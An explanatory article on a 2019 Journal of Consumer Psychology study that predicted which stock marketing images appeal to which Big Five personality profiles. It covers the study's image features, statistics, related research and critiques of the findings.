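# Predicting which marketing images appeal to which people: the 2019 study by Matz, Segalin, Stillwell, Müller and Bos

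## What the study set out to predict

*Predicting the Personal Appeal of Marketing Images Using Computational Methods* (2019) is an article in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* by Sandra Matz, Cristina Segalin, David Stillwell, Sandrine Müller and Maarten Bos. Its three studies examine how appealing a given picture from a company's advertisements or website is to a particular consumer. The authors found that a computer can partly predict this. Their algorithm uses 89 numerical features of the picture, such as its average brightness, to estimate the personality of the people to whom it appeals most. Viewers whose personality is close to that estimate tend to like the picture, and the brand behind it, a little more than the picture's overall popularity would suggest.

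### General and personal appeal

Most earlier research looked for the colours and compositions that make a picture attractive to people in general. Computational aesthetics automates this search with algorithms that predict from a picture's visible properties whether people will like it. This work concerns general appeal, meaning how much people like a picture on average. General appeal can be a poor guide to personal appeal, which is how much one particular person likes the picture.

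Suppose four people rate two holiday photographs from 1 to 7. They give the first, an empty beach at dawn, 7, 6, 2 and 1. In the same order, they give the second, a beach party, 1, 2, 6 and 7. Both photographs average 4, so a marketer who knows only their general appeal has no reason to prefer either. A marketer who knew the viewers would show the empty beach to the first two and the party to the others, raising the average rating to 6.5. Real audiences seldom divide so neatly. Some pictures please nearly everyone, so Matz and her co-authors took general appeal as their baseline and asked what knowledge of the viewer adds to it. Statisticians call this addition incremental predictive power.

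Age and gender are the obvious things to know about a viewer. *No more ‘average’ consumer* (2019), an account of the study from Stillwell's own institution, Cambridge Judge Business School, reports that researchers already knew that the average consumer favours cold colours and symmetrical compositions, and that men prefer saturated (vivid) colours more strongly than women do. The authors thought that such variables "very quickly reach their limits", since one can hardly expect all women of a certain age to share a taste. All four viewers in the example above could be women of 35. This argument from plausibility makes a good case that age and gender leave a great deal unexplained, but it gives no reason to think that personality would explain more. The comparison in the article's abstract is with general appeal, not with age and gender.

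### Five traits and their scores

For personality the authors used the five-factor model, often called the Big Five, which describes a person by scores on five traits. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2016), in *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality*, gave the two ends of each trait roughly as follows:

- Openness to experience: artistic as against conservative.
- Conscientiousness: self-controlled as against easy-going.
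- Extraversion: outgoing as against reserved.
- Agreeableness: compassionate as against antagonistic.
- Neuroticism: emotionally unstable as against stable.

The scores come from a questionnaire, which had 50 items in the first image study. Questionnaires of that length usually have ten statements for each trait. For extraversion, respondents rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). Statements that describe the opposite, such as "I don't talk a lot", are scored in reverse, so a 5 becomes a 1. The extraversion score is the mean of the ten answers.

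A raw score of 3.6 means little without other people's scores for comparison, so researchers often restate it as a distance from the sample's mean, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores around that mean). If the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then 3.6 becomes +0.5. Someone at +1 scores higher than about 84% of people. A personality profile consists of five such numbers. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so "extravert" and "introvert" are only convenient names for the two ends of a continuous scale.

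A picture's image personality is the personality profile, on the same five scales, of the people to whom it appeals most (also called "personality appeal" in the article's abstract). Image-person fit is how closely that profile matches the viewer's own.

A correlation, a number between −1 and 1, is the usual measure of how strongly two such quantities go together. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and at 1 either can be calculated exactly from the other. If the correlation between people's extraversion and their liking for the party photograph were 0.3, its square, 0.09, would be the share of variance explained, where variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Guessing each rating from the viewer's extraversion would then give a total squared error 9% smaller than guessing the mean every time. The advantage looks modest for a single viewer,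 since a person in the upper half for extraversion would have about a 60% chance of being in the upper half for liking the photograph, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of any size does not show what causes what.

### Psychological fit

Matz brought the idea of psychological fit to the project. People tend to favour people and surroundings that match their own personality, and to be happier among them. The 2016 paper gives two reasons for this. A good match helps people act on their needs, and it lets them express, and so maintain, their idea of who they are. Purchases can do both. For example, an extravert who spends money in a pub gets company and also confirmation that they are sociable.

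To find out whether people spend this way, Matz and colleagues worked with a multinational bank based in the UK. In late 2014, 150,000 customers received an emailed survey with a ten-item personality questionnaire and a life satisfaction scale. Only 1,013 completed it. The researchers excluded those who refused access to their bank records or had too little data, which left 625 people. These people had made 76,863 transactions in six months, which the researchers sorted into 59 categories.

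The categories needed personalities too. One hundred workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, imagined spending categories as people and rated them on each trait from −3 to +3. Books came out as introverted (−0.82 on extraversion) and pubs as extraverted (2.22), while gambling scored −2.08 on conscientiousness. With customers and categories on the same standardised scales, the researchers could compute the fit between any customer and any category as a distance, reversed so that a higher number means a better match:

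fit = *m* − √[(O₁ − O₂)² + (C₁ − C₂)² + (E₁ − E₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)² + (N₁ − N₂)²]

The letters stand for the five traits, 1 marks the customer and 2 the category, and *m* is the mean distance.

Customers spent more on categories that fitted their personalities. For example, someone one standard deviation above the mean in extraversion spent about £52 a year more on pub nights than someone one standard deviation below it. The coefficient for fit fell from .09 to .03 when the analysis controlled separately for customers' traits and categories' traits, but it stayed statistically significant.

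The link with happiness was weaker. The researchers averaged the profiles of all the categories in which a customer had bought anything, and customers whose "shopping basket" was closer to their own personality reported greater satisfaction with life. Fit, age, gender, income and total spending together explained only about 1% of the variance in satisfaction. Adding the traits of customers and baskets raised this to 11%, but fit then narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of .05 (*p* = .062), although it was significant when the researchers counted only discretionary spending. Matz and colleagues stressed that fit had a stronger effect than income or total spending, but neither of those had an effect distinguishable from zero in this sample.

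Happier people may also simply be better at buying what suits them. To address that possibility, the researchers ran a small experiment with 79 students from the top and bottom thirds of a group tested for extraversion. They randomly gave each student a £7 voucher for either a bookshop or a bar. The students reported their mood before they got the voucher, when they received it, when they spent it, and after at least half an hour with the book or in the bar. Spending that matched their personality left people happier, but most of the effect came from the introverts, who were much happier with the book, while the extraverts showed no preference. One bookshop and one bar are a narrow basis for a general claim about personality, and Matz and colleagues asked for replications with other products.

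Boyce, Daly and colleagues (2017) put the main objection to the paper in the title of their comment, *Money may buy happiness, but often so little that it doesn't matter*. In their reply, *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*, Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2017) said their critics had mistaken the purpose of the analysis, which was about patterns of spending, not its volume. They also ran a simulation to show that the statistical artifact their critics suspected did not drive the results. Finally, they argued more generally that small effects can be valuable if they are reliable and the data are big.

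Both sides can be right about an effect that explains 1% of the variance. It means next to nothing to a person who wonders how to be happier, but for a company that shows pictures to millions of people, a slight shift in the average response may pay for itself. The argument that small effects can matter across many people therefore suits marketing better than it suits advice on how to live. Matz and her colleagues relied on it in the image study, and Cambridge Judge Business School quotes them as writing that matching pictures to personality "could lead to meaningful gains" for large marketers who do it at scale.

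The image study defined an image's personality by who likes the picture. In 2016, a category's personality had depended on how it seemed to raters, and the hypothesis was that like attracts like. Under the new definition, the beach party may strike everyone as extraverted and still appeal most to some other group, in which case its image personality follows that group. This removes the need to assume that people want pictures resembling themselves. But it also makes fit almost a forecast of liking, so the real test of a link between the two is with new pictures, because a link found in the same pictures and ratings used to build the algorithm would prove little.

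### The authors and the history of the paper

Three of the five authors came from Cambridge. Matz finished a doctorate in psychology there in June 2017, with a thesis called *Psychological Fit in Consumption*, and moved to Columbia Business School the next month, according to Matz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Stillwell, a co-author of the spending paper, lectured on big data analytics and quantitative social science at Cambridge's business school, and Müller worked in Cambridge's psychology department.

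Segalin supplied the computer vision, which uses algorithms to extract information from pictures. She had already worked on the reverse problem. In *The Pictures We Like Are Our Image*, Segalin, Perina and colleagues (2017) inferred people's personality traits from their favourite pictures. In *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality*, Segalin, Celli and colleagues (2017), including Stillwell, did something similar with profile pictures. Segalin was at the University of Verona in 2017 and at the California Institute of Technology when the 2019 article came out.

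Bos led the behavioural economics group at Disney Research, Disney's corporate laboratory. Its purpose, Bos said in Smith School of Business' *The Science Hiding in Mickey's Pixie Dust*, was to "inject useful and new knowledge into the company". Bos (2024) accordingly begins a summary of the project with a practical change in marketing, the shift in focus from the product to the individual customer.

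The work was public two years before the article appeared. Bos presented it at an industry conference on business analytics in the spring of 2017, and on 11 April the trade outlet Loyalty360 published an interview about it, *Can tailoring ads help brands increase customer loyalty?* (2017). Bos said the team could predict "above chance level" which pictures people would like, but that the effects were small and nobody had tried the method on Disney's own advertising. On 26 May Bos chaired a session at the Association for Psychological Science (APS) convention in Boston. APS's *Personalization* (2017) lists the talks, which included the spending paper, a paper by Segalin on inferring personality from images, and the new study, then titled *Personality-Customized Marketing*.

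In Study 1, Matz, Segalin and colleagues collected ratings of pictures from people who had taken a personality test, and trained an algorithm to predict a picture's image personality from its 89 features. In Study 2, they applied the algorithm to new pictures and tested whether image-person fit, the match between a picture's image personality and the viewer's personality, helps predict how much the viewer likes a picture after controlling for its general appeal. In Study 3, they tested whether fit also helps predict viewers' attitudes towards brands and their intentions to buy.

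## How a picture is turned into numbers

A digital picture is already a grid of numbers, because each pixel stores an amount of red, green and blue. A photograph of 1,000 by 800 pixels contains 2.4 million numbers. Few of them are meaningful alone, so a program condenses them into a short list of image features. The 89 features that Matz and her co-authors used fall into four groups: colour, composition, texture and content.

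The first three families largely follow the 82 features that Segalin and colleagues defined for their 2017 study of favourite pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Of these, 20 describe colour, 9 composition, 52 texture and one content (the number of faces). The 2019 study added about 30 features, mostly for content, and had only 59 others, so it cannot have used all 82. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, it also used the aspect ratio, which is not on the Flickr list. The definitions below come from the Flickr study unless otherwise noted.

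### Features built for general appeal

Segalin and colleagues took their features from computational aesthetics, where the usual task is to separate pictures that people rated highly from pictures they rated poorly. One early program sorted more than 70% of 1,664 web pictures correctly. Another, which compared the subject of each picture with its background, was more than 90% accurate on 6,000 pictures, half from each group. A program for paintings was about 65% accurate on a set of 100. These percentages are not comparable because each program sorted different pictures.

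Many of the features measure how well a picture follows photographers' rules of thumb, such as exposing it properly, keeping the subject sharp and placing the subject well. A feature helps predict personal appeal only if some viewers like more of it than others do. If everyone dislikes an underexposed picture equally, brightness is a good predictor of general appeal but doesn't help predict who will like the picture.

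### Colour

The program first converts red, green and blue into hue, saturation and brightness (also called value). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the purest colour, and brightness from 0 for black to 1. For example, a pixel with red 0.9, green 0.6 and blue 0.3 has a brightness of 0.9, the largest of the three numbers. Its saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers divided by the largest, which is 0.6/0.9 or about 0.67. Its hue is 30°, an orange.

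Brightness and saturation each yield a mean and a standard deviation over all pixels. Hue needs different treatment because it is an angle: two reds at 350° and 10° have an ordinary mean of 180°, which is cyan. The researchers therefore computed no mean hue, only a measure of spread called circular variance:

R = 1 − (1/N) √[(Σ cos H)² + (Σ sin H)²]

Here H is the hue of a pixel and N is the number of pixels. The formula treats each hue as an arrow of length 1 and adds the arrows. R is 0 if they all point the same way and 1 if they cancel, as they do when half the pixels are red and half are cyan.

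Three more features estimate the emotional effect of the colours from mean brightness (V) and mean saturation (S). Valence stands for pleasantness, arousal for excitement, and dominance for the viewer's sense of control:

- valence = 0.69V + 0.22S
- arousal = −0.31V + 0.60S
- dominance = −0.76V + 0.32S

| Picture | V | S | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.618 | −0.068 | −0.512 |
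| Dark and saturated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.452 | 0.356 | −0.048 |

The pale picture scores as more pleasant under these formulas, and the dark one as more exciting. The coefficients come from *Effects of color on emotions* (1994), a study of reactions to plain colour chips, so they may not hold for photographs. The original equations also standardise brightness and saturation, as researchers do with personality scores. With raw averages, the emotion scores have no natural zero, and brightness and saturation may be wrongly weighted against each other. If saturation varied less than about 40% as much as brightness across the collection, the pale picture would no longer be the more pleasant one after standardising. The formulas leave out hue, although the same study found blues, greens and purples the most pleasant colours and yellows the least. Because mean brightness and mean saturation are already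 on the list, the three emotion scores add no new information to a linear model.

The colour-name features are easier to interpret. An algorithm that imitates human labelling assigns every pixel one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, green, grey, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. Each feature is the share of pixels with one of those names, so a picture of a beach at dawn might score 0.45 for blue and 0.25 for brown. The last colour feature measures how far the picture's mix of colours is from an even spread over all colours.

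### Composition and texture

Composition features describe how a picture is arranged, whatever it shows. One is the share of pixels that lie on edges, where brightness changes abruptly. A standard algorithm called the Canny detector marks these pixels. A picture of a street market has more of them than a picture of a misty sea. Another algorithm divides the picture into regions of similar pixels and counts the regions. The researchers' examples include one picture with 528 regions and another with 2.

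Photographers often blur the background to draw attention to the subject, an effect known as low depth of field. To detect it, the program splits the picture into layers of coarser and finer detail and cuts it into a four-by-four grid of equal blocks. It then divides the amount of fine detail in the four central blocks by the amount in the whole picture. Detail that fills the frame evenly gives 4/16, or 0.25, while a portrait with 60% of its fine detail in the middle gives 0.6. The program does this separately for hue, saturation and brightness. The method assumes that the subject is in the centre, so it misses a sharp face at the edge of the frame. It can also give a high score to an unblurred picture of a boat in front of a cloudless sky, because the sky has little fine detail.

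The "rule of thirds" features are an even rougher stand-in for the photographers' rule, which is to place important things along the lines that divide a picture into a three-by-three grid. The features are the mean saturation and mean brightness of the grid's central block.

Texture features describe how neighbouring pixels relate. One of them, contrast, starts from a table of how often a pixel with value *i* has a pixel with value *j* immediately to its right. If p(i, j) is the share of such pairs, then

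contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

In a picture 100 pixels wide whose left half is black (0) and right half white (1), each row has 99 neighbouring pairs and only one of them differs, so contrast is 1/99, or about 0.01. If black and white instead alternate in vertical stripes one pixel wide, every pair differs and contrast is 1. Both pictures have the same mean brightness and colour shares, so only the texture feature distinguishes them. If the stripes are horizontal, however, contrast is 0, because the measure compares each pixel only with the one to its right. The many other texture features partly make up for such gaps. They include measures of graininess at several scales and the outputs of 24 filters designed to recognise types of scene.

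### Content

The 2019 study described what a picture shows in much more detail than the Flickr study did. A detector looked for nine kinds of object: people, aeroplanes, bicycles, bottles, buses, cars, cats, motorbikes and chairs. Each kind had two features, the number of objects found and the average size of the boxes the detector drew around them. Three more features described the number of faces, their area and the angle of the head, and another described the area of upper bodies. Two measured visual clutter, and five helped to tell natural pictures from computer graphics.

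Another feature was the number of people in the picture, which the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to count. In the abstract, the researchers describe the features as "automatically extracted", which is true of nearly all of them. A company that wanted to process millions of pictures would need a program to count the people too.

The face features also have a weakness. The 2019 study detected faces with the Viola–Jones detector, a method from 2001. Segalin and colleagues had rejected it for the Flickr pictures because it found only 70% of the faces, and they counted the faces in all 60,000 pictures by hand instead. The detector may work better on stock photographs, where the models are posed and well lit.

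### What favourite pictures reveal about people

The Flickr study tested whether features like these carry any information about personality. Segalin and colleagues recruited 300 paying users of the site, about half of them Italian, by word of mouth and randomly selected 200 of each user's favourite images. The users answered a ten-item personality questionnaire about themselves. Twelve Italian judges who did not know the users then looked through each user's favourites and answered the same questions about that user. The average of the judges' scores is the user's attributed personality.

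The researchers left out one user at a time, trained their models on the other 299 and predicted the missing user's scores. The highest correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68 for attributed traits and 0.26 for self-assessed ones, which correspond to 46% and 7% of the variance in people's rank order. A typical result was weaker, because these are the best of seven methods and five traits. Of the individual features, 48.5% had a statistically significant correlation with attributed traits and 8.3% with self-assessed traits, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

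The gap arises because the judges based their impressions only on the pictures, while the users knew their own history and inner life, little of which shows in a gallery. For example, the judges tended to see users with many faces among their favourites as extraverts (a correlation of 0.53). People also tag pictures for private reasons, such as a friend in the photograph, that measures of colour can't detect. Segalin and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of feature might work better.

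For the 2019 study the lower figure is the more relevant, since its participants described their own personalities.

The two studies also average over different things. The Flickr models drew on 200 pictures to describe one person, so accidental choices largely cancelled out. If differences between people accounted for only 5% of the variation in how blue their favourites are, the average over 200 favourites would still reflect each person's taste well, but a single favourite would be a poor guide to it. A correlation of 0.26 between blueness and a trait would then shrink to about 0.06 with one picture per person. Correlations were similarly small when Segalin and colleagues studied Facebook profile pictures, using one picture from each of 11,736 people. The strongest they listed between a hand-designed feature and a trait was 0.09.

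An algorithm for marketing images has to describe an audience from a single picture, so chance variation averages out across viewers rather than across pictures. The more viewers there are, the better this works. If 40 people like a picture, their average extraversion score will typically be off by about 0.16 standard deviations through sampling alone. That is a large error if the audiences of different pictures differ by only a few tenths of a standard deviation.

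### Hand-designed and learned features

Hand-designed features are valuable because people can understand them. A designer who learns that an audience prefers less saturated pictures knows what to change. In *From Pixels to Market Outcomes*, a guide for marketers, Li and Xie still recommend simple measures of colour and brightness as a fast, objective way to control for basic differences between pictures. But such features don't capture what a picture means. A beach party and a crowd fleeing a flooded beach could have much the same colours, edges and number of people.

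Alternatively, a neural network can find its own features. A convolutional network, the standard type in the 2010s, learns layers of filters from a huge collection of labelled pictures, and its last layers turn any new picture into thousands of numbers. In the Facebook study, Segalin and colleagues compared how well 82 hand-designed features and 4,096 learned ones could distinguish people in the top quarter on a trait from people in the bottom quarter. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The hand-designed features gave 52–55% and the learned ones 59–61%. Using both together was hardly better than using the learned ones alone. The researchers valued the hand-designed features because they were readable, and noted that others mostly use learned ones as a "black box".

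Segalin, Cheng and Cristani (2017), in *Social profiling through image understanding*, also predicted personality from favourite pictures better with a convolutional network than with earlier methods. So there was evidence two years before the marketing study appeared that using readable features reduces accuracy somewhat.

More recent work on paintings supports this. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, predicted how five raters judged 477 paintings, using either 11 hand-designed features or 2,048 learned ones. With the learned features, the share of variance explained in the average beauty rating of abstract paintings rose from 9% to 38.5%, but the share for average liking of the same paintings barely changed, from 27.5% to 27.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the learned features went into a neural network and the hand-designed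 ones into a simple linear model. Single raters were much harder to predict than the average. Models trained on one rater's own judgements reached correlations of 0.09 to 0.27 with hand-designed features and 0.26 to 0.40 with learned ones. Even with learned features, 140 training pictures per person were too few to capture personal taste well.

Today's vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, can also name what a picture shows without special training. *Language of images*, a January 2026 paper by Witte, Heitmann and colleagues, tested several kinds of model on 18 sets of marketing pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right label about 75% of the time with no training for the task. ConvNeXt, a network that processes only images, reached 77% after training on 1,000 pictures from each set. Even the best models had trouble with subjective qualities such as aesthetic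 appeal, on which people disagree too.

Those are matters of personal taste. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, had more success with them by using the vision-language models' internal numbers instead of their written answers. For each of 200 people, they fitted a simple linear model to 100 pictures the person had rated and tested it on 50 others. The predictions correlated with the person's ratings at about 0.6 for photographs and 0.57 for artworks.

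They then reduced the internal numbers to eleven readable attributes, such as vivid colour, lighting and depth of field. The correlation stayed almost as high for photographs (0.56 to 0.60) but fell to between 0.45 and 0.48 for artworks. A short list of readable attributes can therefore work well for photographs, if a modern model measures the attributes.

But much of that success with photographs had little to do with personal taste. When Ryu and Yanaka trained the same models on general appeal instead of the individual's ratings, the correlation was still 0.58 to 0.60 for photographs but dropped to about 0.42 for artworks. Most people in the photograph data agreed with the average. For the 50 who agreed with it least, training on their own ratings helped, raising the correlation in one model from 0.42 to 0.46.

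## The three studies and what they found

For Study 1, the researchers took 1,040 professional pictures from the stock-photo library Shutterstock. The pictures covered dozens of categories, such as nature, buildings and people. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, 745 participants gave 38,740 ratings of how much they liked the pictures. Each person probably rated 52 pictures, since 745 × 52 is exactly 38,740, and each picture received about 37 ratings on average. The participants answered the 50-item personality questionnaire afterwards, so its questions cannot have influenced their ratings.

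### From ratings to an image personality

Neither the abstract of *Predicting the Personal Appeal of Marketing Images Using Computational Methods* nor the Cambridge account gives a formula for image personality, the profile of the people to whom a picture appeals most. One simple procedure that fits the definition is to average the viewers' trait scores, counting each viewer in proportion to their rating. Suppose four people with extraversion scores of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 give a picture of a street parade 7, 4, 5 and 2. The weighted average is

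(7 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5) / 18 = 0.39

The four viewers' plain average is 0, so the parade appeals more to the extraverts among them. Repeating the calculation for the other four traits completes the profile.

Another option is to correlate the trait with the ratings, which gives 0.87 for the parade. Four viewers are far too few for either method, and even 37 leave a large sampling error.

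A model can learn from such noisy profiles because it looks for what many pictures have in common. The simplest kind predicts each trait with a weighted sum:

extraversion = a + b₁ × (share of pink) + b₂ × (mean saturation) + … + b₈₉ × (last feature)

Training the model means choosing the weights that minimize its squared errors on the 1,040 pictures. The abstract mentions only "machine learning algorithms", so the study's model may have been more complex.

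Some of the apparent success will be luck, because there are 89 weights to choose. If the image personalities were pure noise, a weighted sum of 89 features would still explain about 89/1,039, or 8.6%, of their variance in the training pictures. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.29, which would vanish on new pictures.

Researchers have standard ways to guard against this. Samani, Guntuku and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images*, penalised large weights and split their data into ten parts, testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Matz and her co-authors used a more demanding check, applying the trained algorithm to new pictures in Studies 2 and 3.

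### Which features went with which traits

The Cambridge account lists some of the features that correlated with each trait:

| Trait | More appealing to high scorers | Less appealing to high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | blue, black | |
| Conscientiousness | red, at least one person | |
| Extraversion | pink, low saturation, sharpness in the inner part of the picture | |
| Agreeableness | use of light; brown, green, pink, purple, red, yellow | |
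| Neuroticism | image size, aspect ratio, cats | brown, faces |

Some of these associations overlap. Pink is a pale red, so a picture with a lot of pink will often have low saturation too. Agreeableness was associated with six of the eleven colour names, but a picture's colour shares add up to 100%, so a single dislike of black, white and grey pictures could produce all six associations.

Matz and her colleagues concluded that neurotic people "prefer natural images and images with no people", and linked this taste for calm scenes to the envy, loneliness, anxiety and fear that are typical of the trait. The negative correlation with faces supports the claim about people, but the evidence for nature is thinner. The detector looked for nine kinds of object, none of which was a tree, a mountain or the sea, and a picture of a cat is not necessarily a natural scene. A dislike of brown also fits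 poorly with a love of nature, since earth and wood are brown. Many skin tones are brownish too, so the results for brown and for faces could partly be the same result.

The psychological part of the explanation is too flexible. Loneliness could just as easily attract people to pictures of other people, and the same list of attributes would also have explained a preference for faces among neurotic viewers.

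*Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, describes two relevant findings from social media. It reports that neurotic people in a study of over 66,000 Twitter users strongly tended not to show faces in their profile pictures. That fits the result for stock photographs, although people may hide their own face out of shyness and still enjoy looking at strangers. The Twitter study's researchers also estimated personality from tweets rather than a questionnaire. In the Facebook study by Segalin and colleagues, neurotic users tended to post pictures of indoor places, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for nature.

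### How many associations could be luck

Five traits and 89 features make 445 correlations. Even if no feature were related to any trait, about 22 of the correlations would pass the usual 5% significance test. The actual number could be well above or below 22, because many features measure similar things and false positives therefore come in clusters.

The table lists 19 associations, and the Cambridge account indicates there were others. Neither that account nor the abstract gives the total number or mentions a correction for multiple tests. The total matters because chance could easily explain 30 significant correlations but would be unlikely to explain 150.

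The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.011%. If the researchers computed the correlations across the 1,040 pictures, a correlation of 0.06 would meet the 5% threshold and one of about 0.12 would meet the corrected threshold. A correlation of 0.06 explains less than 0.4% of the variance, so an association can be statistically significant but useless to a designer.

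Success on new pictures would show that the algorithm as a whole had learned something, but finding out which of the 19 associations are real requires other data. In *Red Is Open-Minded, Blue Is Conscientious*, Branz, Brockmann and Hinze (2020) studied 179 German university students and their Instagram images. They linked red to openness and blue to conscientiousness, the reverse of what Matz and her colleagues found.

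The students had posted their pictures rather than rated them, which could explain the reversal. Samani and colleagues compared posted and liked pictures for the same Flickr users. Posted pictures predicted personality better overall, and combining posted, liked and profile pictures improved the predictions further, so each kind seems to contain some information that the others lack. Chance could also have produced either pair of colours, and "blue for open people" is not a safe rule until someone repeats the comparison with the same kind of picture.

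An apparent preference for a colour may also be a preference for what the pictures show. Blue pictures in a stock library often show the sea or the sky, so people high in openness might like them because they like to travel. If so, giving a picture of an office a blue tint would not make it more appealing to them. Experiments reported in *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) suggest that what pictures show can hide the relation between a visual feature and appeal, or even reverse it.

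Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, likewise found that content mattered most. When 511 people rated the beauty of 347 photographs, how much people liked a photograph's content was the best predictor of its average rating, ahead of composition, light and colour. This is partly because liking what a picture shows is close to liking the picture. In supplementary analyses, however, the influence of some features on beauty ratings changed with the viewer's personality. Study 1 depends on such differences between viewers, so this result is encouraging for its general idea, but less so for its claims about any particular colour.

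### What fit adds to general appeal

Studies 2 and 3 used the algorithm's output to calculate image-person fit. The following example is invented, and its formula is borrowed from the 2016 spending study, since neither the abstract nor the Cambridge account gives the one used for pictures. Suppose the algorithm assigns a photograph of a misty harbour the profile in the first row:

| | O | C | E | A | N | Distance from picture |
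|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour picture | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ben | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.7 | 3.0 |

Ana's distance is the square root of 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0² + 0.2², which is 0.7. Ben is much further away, mostly because of extraversion and neuroticism, so the picture fits Ana better.

If the harbour picture's average rating is 4.8 out of 7, a model based only on general appeal predicts 4.8 for both viewers. A second model also uses fit. Suppose the average distance is 2.2, and each unit closer than that adds 0.1 points while each unit farther subtracts 0.1. The second model predicts 4.95 for Ana and 4.72 for Ben. If Ana actually gives the picture 6 and Ben gives it 4, the total squared error falls from 2.08 to 1.62.

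That drop in error is the incremental predictive power of fit. It looks large here because both viewers deviate from the average in the predicted direction. Over thousands of ratings, many people would deviate in the other direction. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an effect of this size would explain only about 0.2% of their variance.

The example also shows a weakness of measuring fit as a distance. Someone who scores 0 on every trait is only 0.81 from the harbour picture, almost as close as Ana, whose traits lean the same way as the picture's. Image personalities are averages over many viewers and tend to lie near the middle, so a person with an average profile is close to nearly every picture. If such people also tended to rate all pictures highly, fit would predict liking even if matching had no effect. Controlling for the viewer's own traits, as in the spending study,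 would deal with this, but the abstract mentions only general appeal as the other predictor.

### Liking, brands and intentions to buy

In Studies 2 and 3, a total of 868 new participants evaluated pictures from Shutterstock's holiday, beauty and phone categories. They also rated brands from unappealing to appealing and said how likely they were to buy from them, from "never" to "definitely". Adding image-person fit to general appeal improved the prediction of liking in Study 2, and of brand attitudes and purchase intentions in Study 3.

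The pictures were new, so luck in the training data cannot explain these results. This makes them much better evidence than the list of colours. The effect on attitudes to brands is the most interesting result for marketers, because they have little use for a picture that people enjoy if the enjoyment does not carry over to the product.

Neither the abstract nor the Cambridge account gives the size of the effects. According to a summary by the polling company YouGov, the paper itself describes the impact as fairly small, which agrees with what Bos said in 2017. The type of picture may be one reason. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* cites experiments by Vessel and colleagues in which people largely agreed about real-world scenes but differed much more over unfamiliar, visually varied images. Stock photographs of beaches and phones are mostly real-world scenes, and when people agree about images,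 there are few differences in preference for personality to explain.

Later collections of ratings give mixed evidence on how much personality improves predictions of individual ratings. For *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (2022), Yang, Xu and colleagues collected 438 people's ratings of 31,220 photographs, along with the raters' Big Five scores and other personal information. A model that used information about the viewer predicted individual ratings better than one that did not.

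Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, tested the Big Five separately from other traits and found almost no gain. They asked 2,521 Koreans how strongly pictures motivated them to follow advice such as "Do not smoke", on a scale from 0 to 10. The collection has 28,454 pictures, some from Google and some made by the image generator DALL-E. The researchers then trained language models to predict each person's score. Here are the results with different information about the viewer:

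| Information about the viewer | Correlation with actual scores | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 3.78 |
| Big Five | 0.24 | 3.66 |
| Personal values | 0.25 | 3.40 |

Personality raised the correlation by 0.01 and reduced the typical error by about 3%. Values, such as how much a person cares about security or tradition, improved the predictions more.

Kim and colleagues' test differed from the 2019 one. They measured each trait with only two questions and asked about motivation instead of liking. Their best-performing setup also worked from written descriptions of the pictures, which lose much of the colour and texture that the 2019 algorithm relied on. Still, their results show that a personality profile can add little even when there are tens of thousands of ratings to learn from.

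### Objections to the measures

In Study 3, even participants who ticked a point near "definitely" when asked if they would buy a phone spent no money. A pleasant picture may influence what people say they would buy more than what they actually buy, because buying means giving up something else. Kim and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their advice pictures. They defended ratings as a widely used substitute for behaviour, but acknowledged that ratings may not fully capture how persuasion relates to what people do. Study 3 is evidence that fit predicts what people say about brands, but it does not show whether fit predicts sales.

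The personality scores came from people's own answers too. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, and random errors usually make a real association look weaker, so in this respect the studies may have underestimated the effect of fit. In practice, advertisers rarely have 50 answers from each customer. As YouGov notes in its summary, marketers would need personality data on both their pictures and their customers. If they guessed the customers' traits from other data, the extra error would weaken an effect that is already small.

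Something that goes along with personality might also be responsible for people's tastes, since researchers can randomly assign the pictures people see but not their personalities. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches to Computational Image Aesthetics*, compared ratings from different groups of viewers in two large collections, one of photographs and one of artworks. Ratings differed most by education, followed by experience with photography or art. They did not compare viewers by the Big Five traits. If people who score high on openness also tend to know more about art, a picture that seems to match their personality may instead match their training.

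A company that only wants to choose between two pictures may not need to know why people prefer one, because a prediction can be useful either way. The reason matters if the company turns to a different audience, in which openness and training in art may not go together. It also matters for the theory of psychological fit, which attributes people's preferences to the match between a picture and their personality. Studies 2 and 3 are compatible with that theory, but their results would look much the same if education or familiarity explained the preferences.

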